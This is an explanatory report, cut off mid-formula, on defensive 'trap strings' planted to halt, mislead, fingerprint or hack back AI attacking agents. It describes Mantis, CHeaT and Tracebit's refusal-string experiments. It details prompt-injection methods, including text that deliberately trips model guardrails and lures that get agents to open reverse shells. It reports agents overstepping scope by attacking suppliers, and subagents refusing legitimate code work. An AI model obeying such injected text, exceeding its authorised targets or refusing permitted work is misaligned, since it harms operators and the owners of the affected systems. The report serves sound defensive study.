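# Trap text against AI attackers: harm to legitimate users, countermeasures, law and ethics

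## What trap strings are and how they act on an attacking agent

A trap string is text that a defender plants in its own computer systems to affect an AI agent that breaks in and reads it. The defender can put it in a fake password, a log file, a web page, or the greeting a server sends to anyone who connects. Depending on the text, the agent may stop work, spend hours on a false lead, reveal which AI model it runs on, or run a harmful command on its own operator's computer. Researchers first published the idea in 2024, and by July 2026 at least one security company was offering trap strings to customers.

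Trap strings are meant for attackers that are AI programs, and such attackers exist. In September 2025 the AI developer Anthropic detected a campaign in which a group it judged to be Chinese and state-sponsored used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about thirty organisations. AI agents carried out 80 to 90% of the operation (Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2026, for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy). In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found two models that could complete a simulated 32-step network intrusion without human help, though only against small and weakly defended networks.

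### How an LLM agent attacks

The part of such an attacker that makes the choices is a large language model, or LLM: a program that takes a sequence of text and predicts how it continues, one short piece (a token) at a time. On its own it produces only text. It becomes an LLM agent when someone connects it to tools, such as a command line, and lets it choose an action, read the result and choose again. The software that makes the connection is the harness. It supplies the tools and the standing instructions, runs the commands that the model writes, and passes the output back, sometimes after filtering it. A harness need not be special hacking software. The test attacks in Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) ran on OpenCode and Claude Code, which programmers use for ordinary work. (Tracebit sells decoys for catching intruders, so it has a commercial interest in its own findings.)

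Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, break an attack into a loop of three steps. The model assesses the situation and picks an action, for example a scan for open network ports on the target. The harness carries the action out, and the target responds. The model then takes the response into account and adjusts its plan. The loop runs until the agent reaches its objective or uses up its allowance of rounds or time. In slightly simplified notation, one round is

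$$A(\mathit{obj}, \mathit{env}^{t}) \rightarrow \mathit{env}^{t+1}$$

where $A$ is the agent, $\mathit{obj}$ its objective and $\mathit{env}^{t}$ the state of its surroundings at round $t$. Part of $\mathit{env}$ belongs to the defender, who therefore gets to write some of the input to every round. A trap string changes that input and leaves the agent's program alone.

The model works only from its context, a single running text that holds the operator's instructions, the model's earlier output and the results of its tool calls. The context has a maximum length, which harnesses handle in different ways. PentestGPT, an early tool for penetration testing (mock attacks that a system's owner has authorised), kept only the last five commands in its history, as Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025) note in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*. Other tools call the model once to summarise each result and again to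 decide what to do next. A sentence from the target that survives this trimming or summarising can still influence the attack many steps later.

### Why text from the target can change the agent's course

Ordinary software can keep commands and data apart. A database query, for example, can have fixed slots for user input, and whatever a visitor types into a slot stays data. Cisco, the network equipment maker, points out that nobody can do the same with a prompt, because the model has to interpret its input to work at all. Heckel (2024), in *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats*, likewise attributes the weakness of agents to the fact that instructions and data both reach the model mostly as natural language, and the model processes them in much the same way. Developers increasingly train models to disregard instructions that appear in tool results. This training gives models a tendency, possibly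 a strong one, to ignore such instructions, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026) describes prompt injection, which exploits the gap, as a set of techniques for embedding instructions in a model's input for malicious ends. A defender can use the same techniques against an attacker. In the broad sense, prompt injection covers any text placed in material that a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction or changes course because of it. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for instructions that override the model's own, and by their count only one of their fifteen defensive techniques needs it. Often a false statement is enough. When they wrote in a log that the system's known flaws had all been fixed, the model gave up on flaws it had been about to try. It continued to accept such claims even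 when they appeared somewhere irrelevant, such as inside a web page.

Text that seems to help the agent with its task works better than text that argues against the task. Pasquini and colleagues found that congratulating the agent on its progress and offering a next step works better than bluntly ordering it to ignore all earlier instructions. Heckel first tried long warnings that the attack was immoral and illegal, but the agents ignored nearly all of them. They were much more likely to download a fake attack script from a server that the defender controlled.

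Guardrails provide a way around this. AI developers use them to keep a model from doing harm, partly through training and partly through separate filters run by the model's provider. A triggered guardrail produces a refusal, in which either the model declines to continue or the provider returns an error instead of an answer. *Prompt Injections for Defense* (Schneier, 2026) describes how defenders can use this by planting text that asks for something the guardrails forbid, so that an agent stops following its existing commands when it reads the text.

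When an attacking agent reads a trap string, its guardrails against hacking have already failed to stop it, perhaps because the operator presented the job as an authorised test. Its guardrails on other subjects are still in place, so a paragraph of text can stop a model that was willing to break into a company. Tracebit avoided cybersecurity topics in its strings for this reason. The guardrails also respond to whatever is in the model's context, whether the operator or the target wrote it. An attacker who runs a model without guardrails escapes the effect, and Schneier expects more attackers to do so as locally run models spread.

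### An invented example

Suppose a small freight company keeps its passwords and keys in a cloud provider's secret store and has added one entry that nobody uses.

1. An intruder gets hold of an employee's access key and starts an agent with the goal of gaining administrator rights.
2. The model asks for a list of the secrets in the store. The harness runs the command and returns eleven names.
3. One name looks like an old administrator password, and the model asks to read it.
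4. The store returns the value and logs the read. No employee or program at the company has any reason to open this entry, so the log line sends an alert to the security team.
5. In place of a password, the value holds a few sentences on a subject that the model's developer treats as off limits. The harness adds them to the context, as it would any other result.
6. At its next turn the model refuses to continue. The harness has no new command to run, and the attack halts.

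The unused entry is a decoy, a fake resource with no business purpose. A decoy that raises an alert when someone reads or uses it is called a canary. Security workers also call a fake credential of this kind a honeytoken.

The alert in step 4 is independent of the refusal in step 6, so the security team would still have been warned if the model had ignored the text. How useful a warning is on its own depends on speed. *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026) reports that in Tracebit's earlier trials the strongest models took a critical action within 14 minutes on average, and that canaries gave the defender a head start of roughly eight minutes. Agents do seem to find the decoys. In Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries*, from November 2026, all 59 runs of one attack framework touched a canary, most of them within five minutes. A refusal gives the defender longer to act, but the intruder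 at the freight company still has a working key and can start a new run with a clean context, so someone has to revoke the key.

The six steps don't require the agent to be hostile, either. The same text could have stopped the company's own maintenance agent if that agent had opened the entry. A benign agent is an LLM agent that acts for someone entitled to use the system. A trap that fires on a benign agent or a legitimate person has produced a false positive.

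### Four kinds of trap and where each takes effect

Trap strings fall into four kinds by what they cause an agent to do. It also matters whether the effect occurs in the model's context, on a machine the defender owns, or on the machine the attacker works from, because laws against computer intrusion depend largely on whose computer someone has entered or damaged.

A refusal string triggers the attacking model's guardrails so that it stops, as in the example. The best documented are Tracebit's strings of July 2026, which the company named context bombs. Tracebit placed each in a decoy secret inside an Amazon cloud account with about 300 resources. Text on sensitive biological subjects stopped the leading Western models most reliably, while politically sensitive subjects worked better on Chinese models served by Chinese companies. The hard part was getting a string to work in the middle of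 an attack, when the agent's context may already hold tens of thousands of tokens. A string that produces a refusal when it is nearly all the text in the context mostly fails at that point. Tracebit tested many candidates on agents doing routine tasks in a small simulated account and discarded most of them. A refusal string takes effect in the model's context, which is on the model provider's servers, or on the attacker's own hardware if the model runs locally. The defender sends no program there, only text that the agent asked for.

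Some texts act in the same place as refusal strings but stop an agent without relying on guardrails or a safety refusal. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues found short runs of tokens, rare in training data, that made certain open models produce garbage. Tracebit's *Context Bombs Against Abliterated AI Models*, from September 2026, describes a text that stopped both a Chinese model and an "abliterated" version of it, one with its refusals removed.

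Misleading traps are false documents, leads or services that waste an agent's effort or steer it away from real targets. One of the nine traps in Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) is a fake penetration-test report that labels the real targets as canaries. Some agents believed its warnings and stopped early, without exploiting the weaknesses they had come for. These traps also act on the agent's context, and the wasted requests mostly go to the defender's own decoys. It is harder to say where traps that induce heavy computation act. Another of Tracebit's nine gets the agent to do real work cracking encryption, and Ayzenshteyn and colleagues got agents to guess passwords by brute force. Such work can tie up the attacker's machine, although the agent itself starts the work and uses the attacker's own tools.

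An identifying trap gets an agent to reveal that it is an AI, or which model and harness it runs on. For *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) put a honeypot, a deliberately vulnerable server, on the public internet and hid requests to any visiting LLM in its login banner, command output and files. Conventional bots cannot follow a request in plain language, and humans need several seconds to read it and type a reply, whereas the agents in the researchers' trials typically answered within 1.7 seconds. A visitor that complied quickly was therefore probably an LLM agent. Over about three months, the server logged 8,130,731 attempts, among them eight possible agents. At least one of the eight replied so slowly that the researchers suspected it was a person playing along.

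Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) go further in *Say Shibboleth* and infer both the agent's model and its harness. Their fake service withholds valuable-looking credentials until the visitor names its model and writes some text, such as a record of the change it wants to make. Models phrase such records differently, so the text helps identify the model even when the declared name is false. To identify the harness, the service can hand over a credential and check what the agent later uses to log in. If the agent tries a masked version, its harness evidently hides secrets from the model. The defender collects all this evidence on its own machine, from requests that the agent chose to send.

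Counter-attack traps lead the agent to run something harmful on its operator's computer. The standard example is Mantis, which Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese built in 2024. Mantis can also run in a milder mode.

### How Mantis works

Mantis adds decoy services to a machine alongside its real ones. One is a file server that accepts anonymous logins. Another is a web login page with a well-known flaw and an error message that hints at it. The researchers picked these because they are common in hacking exercises, which models have presumably seen often in training. Mantis can also hide a note in the information a decoy sends about itself, stating that the decoy is vulnerable, so that agents try it first.

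Mantis does nothing further until a visitor exploits the decoy. This activation event alerts a component called the injection manager, which composes a prompt injection for the decoy to include in its next reply. Pasquini and colleagues give two reasons for the delay. A visitor who has just exploited a flaw is probably hostile, whereas one who has only connected may not be, and an agent that has just made progress is easier to steer. Mantis hides the injected text from people by wrapping it in control codes that make terminals conceal it, or in comments that browsers do not display. The agent still reads the text because it works from the raw output.

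Passive mode is a misleading trap. The injected text sends the agent to a tarpit, a second fake file server that runs on the defender's machine and has endless folders. Each time the agent opens a folder, Mantis generates new ones with names that suggest backups or certificates, and hints again that the vital file is deeper down. The agents in the experiments never turned back. Mantis can also list thousands of folders at once, which fills the model's context and raises the operator's bill, since providers charge by the token.

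In active mode, the text induces the agent to open a reverse shell, a connection that lets the defender run commands on the attacker's machine. Agents often balked at a command that plainly did this, but were more likely to fetch a script from the defender's server and run it without inspecting it. Once the connection opens, Mantis runs a test command to confirm that it works, and a person or another program can take over. Across both modes, Mantis achieved its aim in about 95% of the researchers' trials, all run in isolated environments. An attacker can limit the active mode's effect by confining the agent to a sealed-off machine.

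The active mode differs from everything described so far because it takes effect on the attacker's machine. The researchers themselves call it hacking back, the usual term for a victim responding to an attack by accessing or damaging a computer it does not own, and they acknowledge that it raises legal and ethical concerns. A defender can also get an agent to run code without involving the attacker's computer. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues list a separate technique in which an agent already inside the defender's host runs a planted script there. The script appears to switch off the security software but actually sounds an alarm.

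### A short history of the idea

Three works introduced defensive prompt injection in October 2024: the Mantis paper, Reworr and Volkov's honeypot study, and Heckel's research at Cambridge under Adrian Weller. In August 2025 Ayzenshteyn and colleagues presented *Cloak, Honey, Trap* at the USENIX Security conference. It catalogues fifteen techniques and introduces CHeaT, a tool that plants them automatically. Tracebit's context bombs followed in July 2026. The company said it got the idea from malware authors, who had already been hiding text in their programs to mislead or switch off AI tools that inspect them.

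The 2025 catalogue already included the deliberate triggering of safeguards, illustrated by a dangerous question in a login banner, though Tracebit wrote that it knew of nobody who had placed such strings defensively before. Tracebit's contribution was to get such strings to work deep into long attacks on a realistic cloud account, and to measure the result.

In July 2026, "context bomb" meant only a refusal string. In October, Tracebit explicitly widened the term to a family of traps that includes false documents, slow services and lures that get an agent to disclose its access and intentions, so figures for "context bombs" from the two studies measure different things. *Say Shibboleth*, in November, described traps that don't rely on injected instructions. Pasquini and colleagues designed them this way because models and harnesses are getting better at resisting prompt injection.

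## How much protection trap strings have given in tests

So far, almost all the evidence on how well trap strings protect systems comes from laboratory tests. Researchers build a system with known security holes, let an AI agent attack it many times with and without traps, and compare how often the attacks succeed. In nearly all of these comparisons, the agent succeeded less often when traps were present. But most of the figures come from people who built the traps or sell them, and only one small set of experiments tests how much protection a trap adds once the owner has closed the holes.

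### Mantis and CHeaT

Pasquini and colleagues tested Mantis in 2024 on three practice machines that the training site HackTheBox rates as very easy. Each machine hides a secret string, and the attacker wins by retrieving it within 30 rounds. The defender wins only if the attacker fails and also falls for the sabotage, either by opening the reverse shell or by staying in the tarpit until its rounds run out. The researchers used three attack agents with public code, running mainly on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and repeated each set-up ten times. Without Mantis, the agents retrieved the string in 134 of 150 runs (89%). With Mantis, they retrieved it in under 3% of runs, and the sabotage worked in 95.4%.

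The researchers chose easy machines because an agent's failure can't be credited to a trap if the agent would have failed anyway. On two harder machines, their best agent failed in all ten undefended attempts. Most of Mantis's failures involved the fake web login page. Agents often got the syntax of their attack on the page wrong, gave up, and moved on to the machine's real weak service without receiving the injected text.

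In CHeaT, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues first tested each technique separately. They wrote 249 trap texts, planted them in 17 kinds of places that attackers read, such as file names, command histories and login banners, and fed the results to three attack tools. The tools ran on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. The average success rate ranged from 55% to 68% across the models. Wrapping the texts in an explicit prompt injection mostly lowered the success rate, often because the model or its provider noticed the manipulation. For false statements, "success" meant only that the claim ended up in the agent's running notes. An agent can write down a false claim and still break in, so these percentages don't measure how many attacks were stopped.

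The same researchers also ran full attacks on eleven practice machines, using one tool (PentestGPT with GPT-4o). The agent attacked each machine three times without traps and three times with ten traps planted. It never broke into a machine with traps, which the researchers report as a 100% success rate for the traps. But it also failed to break into four of the machines without traps, so the evidence that traps help comes from the other seven, with three defended runs each.

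All of these models date from 2024, and the agents built on them regularly failed because they mistyped commands. The results show that trap strings can work, but they are a poor guide to how a current agent would perform against them.

### Refusal strings in a cloud account

Tracebit published the main test of refusal strings in July 2026. That same week Tracebit, which sells canaries, told its newsletter subscribers that canaries containing the strings were already on sale.

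The simulated Amazon cloud account had about 300 resources and deliberate misconfigurations that opened ten attack paths. The simplest path was to collect exposed credentials. One of the most serious was to rewrite an access policy to give administrator rights to a role the agent controlled. Each agent started with the keys of a low-privilege user and was told to act as a red teamer (a tester who plays the attacker), explore everything, and have as much impact as possible without destroying anything. The comparison used two versions of the account, identical except that one had no decoys and the other had a single decoy secret containing a refusal string.

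Tracebit scored 152 runs by five models, some with the trap string and some without it. With the string in place, the share of runs that reached administrator access fell from 57% to 5%. Full compromise, meaning administrator access plus a lasting foothold, fell from 36% to 1%. The share that completed at least one of the ten paths fell from 91% to 15%.

| Model | Measure | No decoy | With refusal string |
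|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Administrator access | 93% | 0% |
| GLM 5.2 | Administrator access | 64% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Any attack path | 90% | 0% |
| DeepSeek 4 Pro | Any attack path | 100% | 13% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Any attack path | 80% | 22% |

Tracebit highlights different measures for different models, so the first two rows can't be compared directly with the other three. Kimi K2.6 was the least affected of the five models. It still completed a path in more than a fifth of its runs, although it was also the least able to reach administrator access in the first place.

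The strings reduced the rate of administrator access more than the rate of completing at least one attack path, because a refusal string has no effect until the agent reads it. An agent can collect a few credentials before it opens the decoy, but the serious attacks took so much exploring that the agent nearly always found the decoy before completing them. In the accounts with a string, no model's median run got further than moving between identities or reading some specific protected data.

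The overall drop is much too large to be chance, but the zeros for individual models are less certain. If Tracebit divided the runs evenly, each model had about 15 in each condition, and zero successes in 15 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 20%. Tracebit also didn't test an ordinary canary in place of the refusal string, which would have separated the effect of the text from the effect of meeting a decoy. Meeting a decoy could have had some effect, since agents in Tracebit's earlier trials were significantly less likely to reach the worst outcomes when warned about possible deception. It probably explains only a small part of the result, because a refusal ends a run so abruptly.

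A bigger problem for defenders is that these strings had passed Tracebit's screening and covered topics chosen to suit each model. Someone who writes a new string, or doesn't know which model will attack, will probably get less protection. None of the five models was from OpenAI. Tracebit also couldn't test Anthropic's Fable 5, because the model's own guardrails blocked the attack from the start.

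Each run in the test was also a single attempt, whereas a real attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of reaching administrator access, fourteen attempts would give the attacker a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. However, every run that completed an attack path also set off the canary's alert, so the defender would normally be warned well before the fourteenth attempt. The protection would then depend on a prompt human response as well as the string, and the experiment measured only the effect of the string.

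### Traps that mislead or delay

In October 2026 Tracebit published a larger study that tested nine other traps on seven models. Most of these traps mislead the agent or waste its effort. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Cyber and Astra, Anthropic's Opus, and the Chinese models Kimi, Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM 5.3. Each agent had two hours to reach up to nine objectives, which involved reading protected data, running code or gaining privileges. Tracebit tested each trap alone and then all nine together, with roughly ten runs for each model and set-up, and 773 in total.

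The baseline account already contained ordinary canaries, so this comparison, unlike July's, isolates what the new traps added. Tracebit excluded runs that ended in a refusal, a block by the model's provider or a technical failure, rather than counting them as defensive successes.

With all nine traps in place, the average number of objectives reached per run fell from 2.48 to 0.23. The number of runs that reached at least one objective fell from 70 of 71 at baseline to 13 of 70. Astra reached an objective in eight of its ten runs with the traps, Opus in three and GLM in two. The other four models, which had succeeded in 39 of 40 baseline runs, failed in all 40 runs with the traps.

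Most of the protection against those four came from a single document, a fake penetration-test report that labels real targets as canaries. By itself, it cut their successful runs from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40. Astra, however, reached objectives sooner when the report was there, according to Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs*, the longer write-up of the study.

Some models were slower but still succeeded. The encryption-cracking trap raised GLM's average time to a first objective from 4.0 minutes to 31.2, but GLM reached an objective in all ten runs, as it had without the trap. The nine traps together lengthened Astra's average run from 9 minutes to 81 and reduced the objectives it completed per run from 2.4 to 1.1. Such a delay is useful if someone reads the canary's alert and cuts off the agent's access in the meantime, but otherwise GLM still gets in about half an hour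 later.

Averages of time to first objective are also easy to misread, because they leave out every run that never reached one. GPT-5.6 Cyber reached an objective in only four of its ten runs against one trap, so its average excludes the six runs in which the trap worked best. Counting how many runs have reached an objective by a fixed time avoids this problem. After five minutes, 41 of 71 baseline runs had reached an objective, compared with none of the 70 runs that faced all nine traps.

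In Tracebit's tests, the model fees per objective reached rose 23-fold, from $1.33 to $31.10, across six models. GPT-5.6 Cyber is excluded because its cost records were incomplete. Most of the increase came from the attackers reaching far fewer objectives. The cost per run rose by a factor of 1.6 to 3.9, depending on the model. Astra's rose from $5.55 to $21.77, which would hardly deter anyone who expects to profit from breaking into a company. Tracebit points out that some attackers have plenty of time and money and can run attempts in parallel, and it considers keeping agents away from their objectives more valuable than raising their costs.

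The two Tracebit studies report different findings about stronger attackers, but both can be true because refusal strings and misleading traps work differently. In July, administrator access dropped to zero for the two most capable models, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In October, Tracebit wrote that more capable models had already proved harder to deceive. A refusal string depends on the attacking model's guardrails, and skill at hacking doesn't help a model get past its own guardrails. A misleading trap has to make the agent believe something false or pursue something worthless, and a better reasoner may recognize the trap. Astra's baseline score was about average for the seven models, though, so the number of objectives it can reach without interference doesn't explain its resistance.

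Some evidence comes from outside Tracebit. In *Hacking the Hackers*, Prinos, Brush and Denton (2026) of Horizon3.ai, another security company, compared 10,962 decisions by 21 models with those of 47 human red-teamers. They concluded that deception still works on AI attackers, but for different reasons than it works on people. They counted individual decisions, so their results don't indicate how many complete intrusions a trap would prevent.

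### What traps add to ordinary hardening

Tracebit explained in November 2026 that it deliberately leaves the simulated companies in its tests vulnerable and scatters clues that lead from the first foothold to the sensitive data. Without deception, an agent needs about 15 to 20 minutes to compromise a company completely. The machines in the Mantis and CHeaT experiments also had deliberate holes. This is a sensible way to test whether a trap can affect an attack, since agents have to succeed often enough for a drop to be visible. It is less useful to a defender who is deciding whether to install traps, because that defender can also close the holes. Security workers call this hardening, and it means removing leaked passwords, fixing permissions and switching off pages that should never have been public.

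Write $p_H$ for the attacker's success rate against a hardened system and $p_{H+T}$ for its success rate against the same system with a trap added. The prevention that the trap adds is

$$p_H - p_{H+T} \le p_H$$

because a success rate can't fall below zero. If hardening already cuts successful attacks to 5%, a perfect trap prevents at most another 5 percentage points, however large an effect it had on the unhardened system. A study without a hardened condition (often called a hardened arm) can't estimate this quantity at all.

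In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) directly measured how much protection traps gave in a small test. The target was a mock service that held invented records, and its weakness was a debugging page that displayed the real key for exporting them. Ghifiardi used only ordinary decoys and fake credentials, with no prompt injection.

His first study was a single session in each of three set-ups, using a model with 9.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), small enough to run on his own machine. In the two set-ups with decoys, the agent never touched one. It read the real key on the debugging page and exported the records within six requests. In the set-up without decoys, it found the key but ran out of time trying wrong addresses. The agent did better with decoys than without, but one session per set-up is too few to establish that decoys help the attacker. The sessions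 do show that an agent with a working route may have no reason to look at decoys beside it.

Ghifiardi therefore moved the bait to the place where the leak had been. His second study had three conditions with 20 sessions each, using an even smaller model of 4 billion parameters:

- At baseline, the debugging page leaked the real key. The agent exported the records in 20 of 20 sessions.
- With hardening alone, the page returned a "not found" error. The agent exported the records in 0 of 20.
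- With hardening plus deception, the page displayed a honeytoken, and the system blocked any client that tried to use it for 15 minutes. The agent again exported the records in 0 of 20.

Replacing the real key with a fake one also removes the leak, and removing the leak was enough to explain the drop from 20 of 20 to 0 of 20. Without the middle condition, the study would have made deception look highly effective, since chance would produce a difference that large only about twice in a million tries. The honeytoken did add detection. The system identified and cut off the attacking client in 19 of the 20 sessions, which hardening alone could not do. In the remaining session, the agent tried another invalid key, which the service rejected without raising an alarm.

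The Mantis, CHeaT and Tracebit results overstate protection in a different way. Those experiments left the weaknesses open in both conditions, so the measured protection did not include the effect of a repair. The figures can be accurate for the systems tested but too high for a better-maintained one. None of the experiments tested a hardened system, so the size of the overstatement is unknown.

Ghifiardi's test could not show whether the honeytoken prevents exports, because hardening had already reduced them to zero. With 20 sessions, zero exports is also compatible with a true rate of up to 16%. The model was tiny by current standards, it had only eight requests per session, and its instructions told it where to find both the debugging page and the export function. A larger model with more time might have found another way into the hardened service, giving a trap an attack to stop. Ghifiardi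 also did not test refusal strings, which can end an attack without waiting for the defender to block anyone.

The best argument for traps as prevention is that owners can harden a system only against weaknesses they know about. In the Mantis experiments, Pasquini and colleagues explicitly assume that the defender doesn't know the machine's flaws and so can't patch them before the attack. That is often realistic. A company with hundreds of cloud resources will usually have overlooked something, and a trap can work without the owner knowing what it is. A convincing test would leave one flaw of a kind that real administrators miss in a competently hardened account, then let strong agents attack it with and without traps. Nobody has published such a test so far, but the benefit would probably be smaller than in Tracebit's wide-open accounts and larger than the zero in Ghifiardi's study.

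The case for detection is stronger, since an alert is useful however well the owner has hardened the system. In his third study, Ghifiardi measured how quickly an alert could lead to a response. On a small server in Google's cloud, he gave an attacking client a valid access token, so that only detection could stop it, and had the client log in to a honeypot. The honeypot's alert caused the system to cut the client off, and within 303 milliseconds of the start of the login, the system had refused the client's next attempt to export records. A legitimate client on the same service completed all 100 of its requests. This was one scripted check, and an earlier version of the system took 266 milliseconds, so the figures show only that such a response can be very fast. The speed also leaves no time for a person to check whether the client is an intruder, and in Ghifiardi's fourth study a legitimate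 agent took the bait and lost its access.

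## When a harmless agent or person reads the trap

Defenders who use decoys assume that legitimate users never touch them, so they can block any client that opens one with little risk of blocking a legitimate user. Ghifiardi points out that this depends on harmless clients following their instructions, which LLM agents don't always do.

The premise was never perfectly true of people, who sometimes mistype names or open things out of curiosity. But employees mostly know which entries they need, and nobody asks them to read everything in a secret store. An LLM agent often starts a task without that knowledge, so it lists what exists and opens whatever looks relevant, as an intruder would.

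A trap can harm a legitimate user in three ways. A refusal string can interrupt an agent's work, an automatic response can block a client from the system, and a false document can mislead an agent or the staff who rely on it.

### Who has an honest reason to open a decoy

The invented freight company has eleven entries in its secret store, one of them unused. A coding agent that needs the database password will normally request that password by name. In its advice on benign use, Tracebit assumes that an attacking agent is more likely to go through every secret than an agent troubleshooting one problem. That is probably right for narrow tasks but less convincing for broad ones, such as finding out why last night's deployment failed or checking which stored keys still work.

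Secret scanners search code and storage for passwords left in the wrong place. They read everything they can reach, and a convincing decoy matches what they look for. Some also test the keys they find, which sets off even a honeytoken that raises an alert only when used.

Inventory tools are less of a worry, because most list names and settings without opening the values. A backup tool does open them. If it contains no language model, a refusal string can't stop it, but the canary still raises an alert. The backup then holds a copy of the string where no canary covers it. An agent that searches the backup months later could stop without anyone learning why.

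Hired penetration testers use the same methods as attackers, and often the same software. Tracebit told the agents in its July test to act as red teamers, so the results apply to a hired tester's agent about as well as to a criminal's. The tester has the owner's permission, but this doesn't change how a model reacts to the string.

A tester's agent can also stray outside the systems it has permission to attack. Sophos' *When AI doesn't know the target is real* warns that an agent a company points at its own systems may also attack its suppliers. It cites an evaluation authorised by Anthropic that ended with a live package on a public registry, and the package touched 15 systems. An agent that reads a trap at a supplier doesn't count as benign there, because the supplier never gave it permission. The supplier would presumably want it to stop.

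After a break-in, incident responders examine whatever the intruder touched, which usually includes the decoys. If they give the logs to a model to summarise, a trap string in the logs may make the model refuse halfway through. This interruption would harm responders more than other readers because their work is urgent.

### When the string interrupts ordinary work

Refusal strings can stop agents that are doing nothing wrong. Tracebit relied on this when it screened its strings on agents doing routine tasks. Tracebit does not report how many routine tasks the final strings stopped, but having a harmless task evidently does little to protect an agent that has read such a string.

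Something similar happened by accident in April 2026. In *When Your Coding Agent Refuses to Edit Your Own Code*, Pico (2026) describes a Claude Code user who assigned five subagents (helpers that the main agent launches for parts of a job) to reorganise the code of a legitimate open-source project. Three of them refused to write any code. Claude Code added a reminder to every file and search result they read, to keep the model from improving malware, but one sentence in the reminder, taken literally, forbade improving any code.

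The reminder came from the agents' own harness, which a model has more reason to obey than a file it happens to read. The case therefore probably overstates how often a planted instruction would stop legitimate work. The other two subagents carried on, so such interruptions can be inconsistent and hard to reproduce.

A refusal can persist because the harness resends the whole context, including the string, to the model at every turn. Anthropic's developer guide *Handle streaming refusals* says that developers must reset the context after one of Anthropic's safety filters intervenes, or the refusals will continue. Retrying the same request on the same model usually brings another refusal.

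Resetting the agent by clearing its whole history also erases useful information, such as which of twelve servers it had already updated. The developer can instead remove only the turn that caused the refusal, but then the agent has no record of having opened the decoy and may open it again.

Even a full reset may not be enough if the agent keeps notes outside its context. Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, tested ARTEX, an open-source attack framework whose database persists between tasks. In 147 of 176 runs, its tools returned records from other tasks. A maintenance agent with a similar memory could save a trap string during one task and stop again when it reads the string in a later one.

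The operator may also be slow to notice. According to Anthropic, a refusal by its filters is returned as a successful response, even in a batch of requests, so monitoring that counts only errors will miss it. A nightly job could fail this way for some time before anyone noticed. The response does name the policy category behind the refusal, and a biology warning on a server maintenance job would be a good clue to the cause. Anthropic also recommends automatically retrying refused requests on a different model. A company that does this may lose very little, provided the second model doesn't also refuse.

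### When the system blocks a legitimate client

The clearest recorded false positive comes from Ghifiardi's fourth study. On 14 November 2026 he ran four engagements on the mock service from his second study, with the honeytoken and the 15-minute block in place. Each engagement involved a group of attacking agents and one legitimate agent.

In one engagement, all the agents ran on a model with 4 billion parameters. The legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions. It opened the debugging page anyway, found what looked like a leaked key, preferred that to its own, and lost its access.

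In one of the other three engagements, a fixed script replaced the model, and the legitimate client exported its records normally. In another, which used the 9.7-billion-parameter model, the legitimate agent saw the bait and left it alone, but it never exported anything. In the third, the legitimate agent ran out of its allowance before it exported any records.

This is one false positive in one engagement, with a model far smaller than those companies normally trust with real work. It refutes the claim that legitimate clients never touch bait, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often they do. A stronger model might keep to its assigned key more reliably, but it might also be more likely to try whatever else it had found if that key stopped working. Bait has to look useful to attract an attacker, so it may also look useful to an agent trying hard to finish a legitimate job.

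Roh and colleagues carried out one of the few checks on harmless traffic. In their system, a router in front of a web application monitors each client. The router classifies a client as a confirmed attacker if it uses a honeytoken, opens a decoy, or sends an attack to a part of the application that the defender expected to be weak. It then sends all of that client's later requests to an isolated copy of the application.

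After every deception run against ARTEX, the researchers sent a harmless crawler (a program that follows links) through the application. The router treated the crawler as normal in 115 of 117 runs and as suspect in the other two, but never confirmed it as an attacker. Both suspect runs were on the same application, whose broken links produced a burst of "not found" errors.

The result is encouraging, but the crawler only followed links. It didn't log in, search, upload anything or call an API, and it had no task that might lead it to try a key. Even for crawlers like this one, zero confirmations in 117 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

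A mistake by this router could be worse than a block, because a blocked customer at least sees an error message and can call to complain. The router never moves a client back, so a customer it wrongly confirmed would stay on the copy. The copy has its own storage, so any order the customer placed there would presumably never reach the company.

### When staff believe a false document

The fake penetration-test report in Tracebit's October study, which labels real targets as canaries, was very effective at misleading attacking agents. A company's own security agent could be misled too. Suppose the freight company asks an agent to review its cloud account and list what needs fixing. The agent finds the report, concludes that the dangerous entries are decoys, and leaves them off the list. The holes stay open, and the review gives the company false assurance. A hired tester's agent could make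 the same mistake, as could a new employee who finds the report in a shared folder. Nobody has tested the report on agents doing a security review, but Tracebit's experiment came close, since its agents had an investigation task.

False information can also reach staff through a tester's findings. Roh and colleagues planted fake secrets and read what ARTEX wrote about them. In 30 of 110 valid runs, it reported one as a genuine finding, and in 20 of those it had no working attack. A client whose tester relied on a tool like this could receive a report built around a fake key and spend a day replacing it. In five of the 30 runs, ARTEX correctly called another item a decoy in the same report, so a tester who has spotted one trap may still have believed another.

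A false belief is harder to correct than an interruption or a block, because there may be no visible error to prompt an investigation. It can also outlast the trap, since deleting the fake report doesn't correct the summaries, repair tickets and slides that people have already based on it.

### How many firings are attacks

Even a trap that rarely fires on legitimate users can produce mostly false alarms, because legitimate users far outnumber attackers. As an invented example, suppose that 1 session in 10,000 is hostile, where a session is one stretch of work by one client. The trap fires on 90% of hostile sessions and 0.5% of benign ones.

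Suppose 100 of a million sessions are hostile, and the trap fires on 90 of them. If it also fires on 0.5% of the benign sessions, it produces about 5,000 false alarms, and only about 1.8% of all firings are attacks. If it fires on 0.001% of benign sessions instead, it produces about 10 false alarms, and 90% of firings are attacks.

In symbols, with *p* for the share of sessions that are hostile, *t* for the chance that the trap fires on a hostile session and *f* for the chance that it fires on a benign one,

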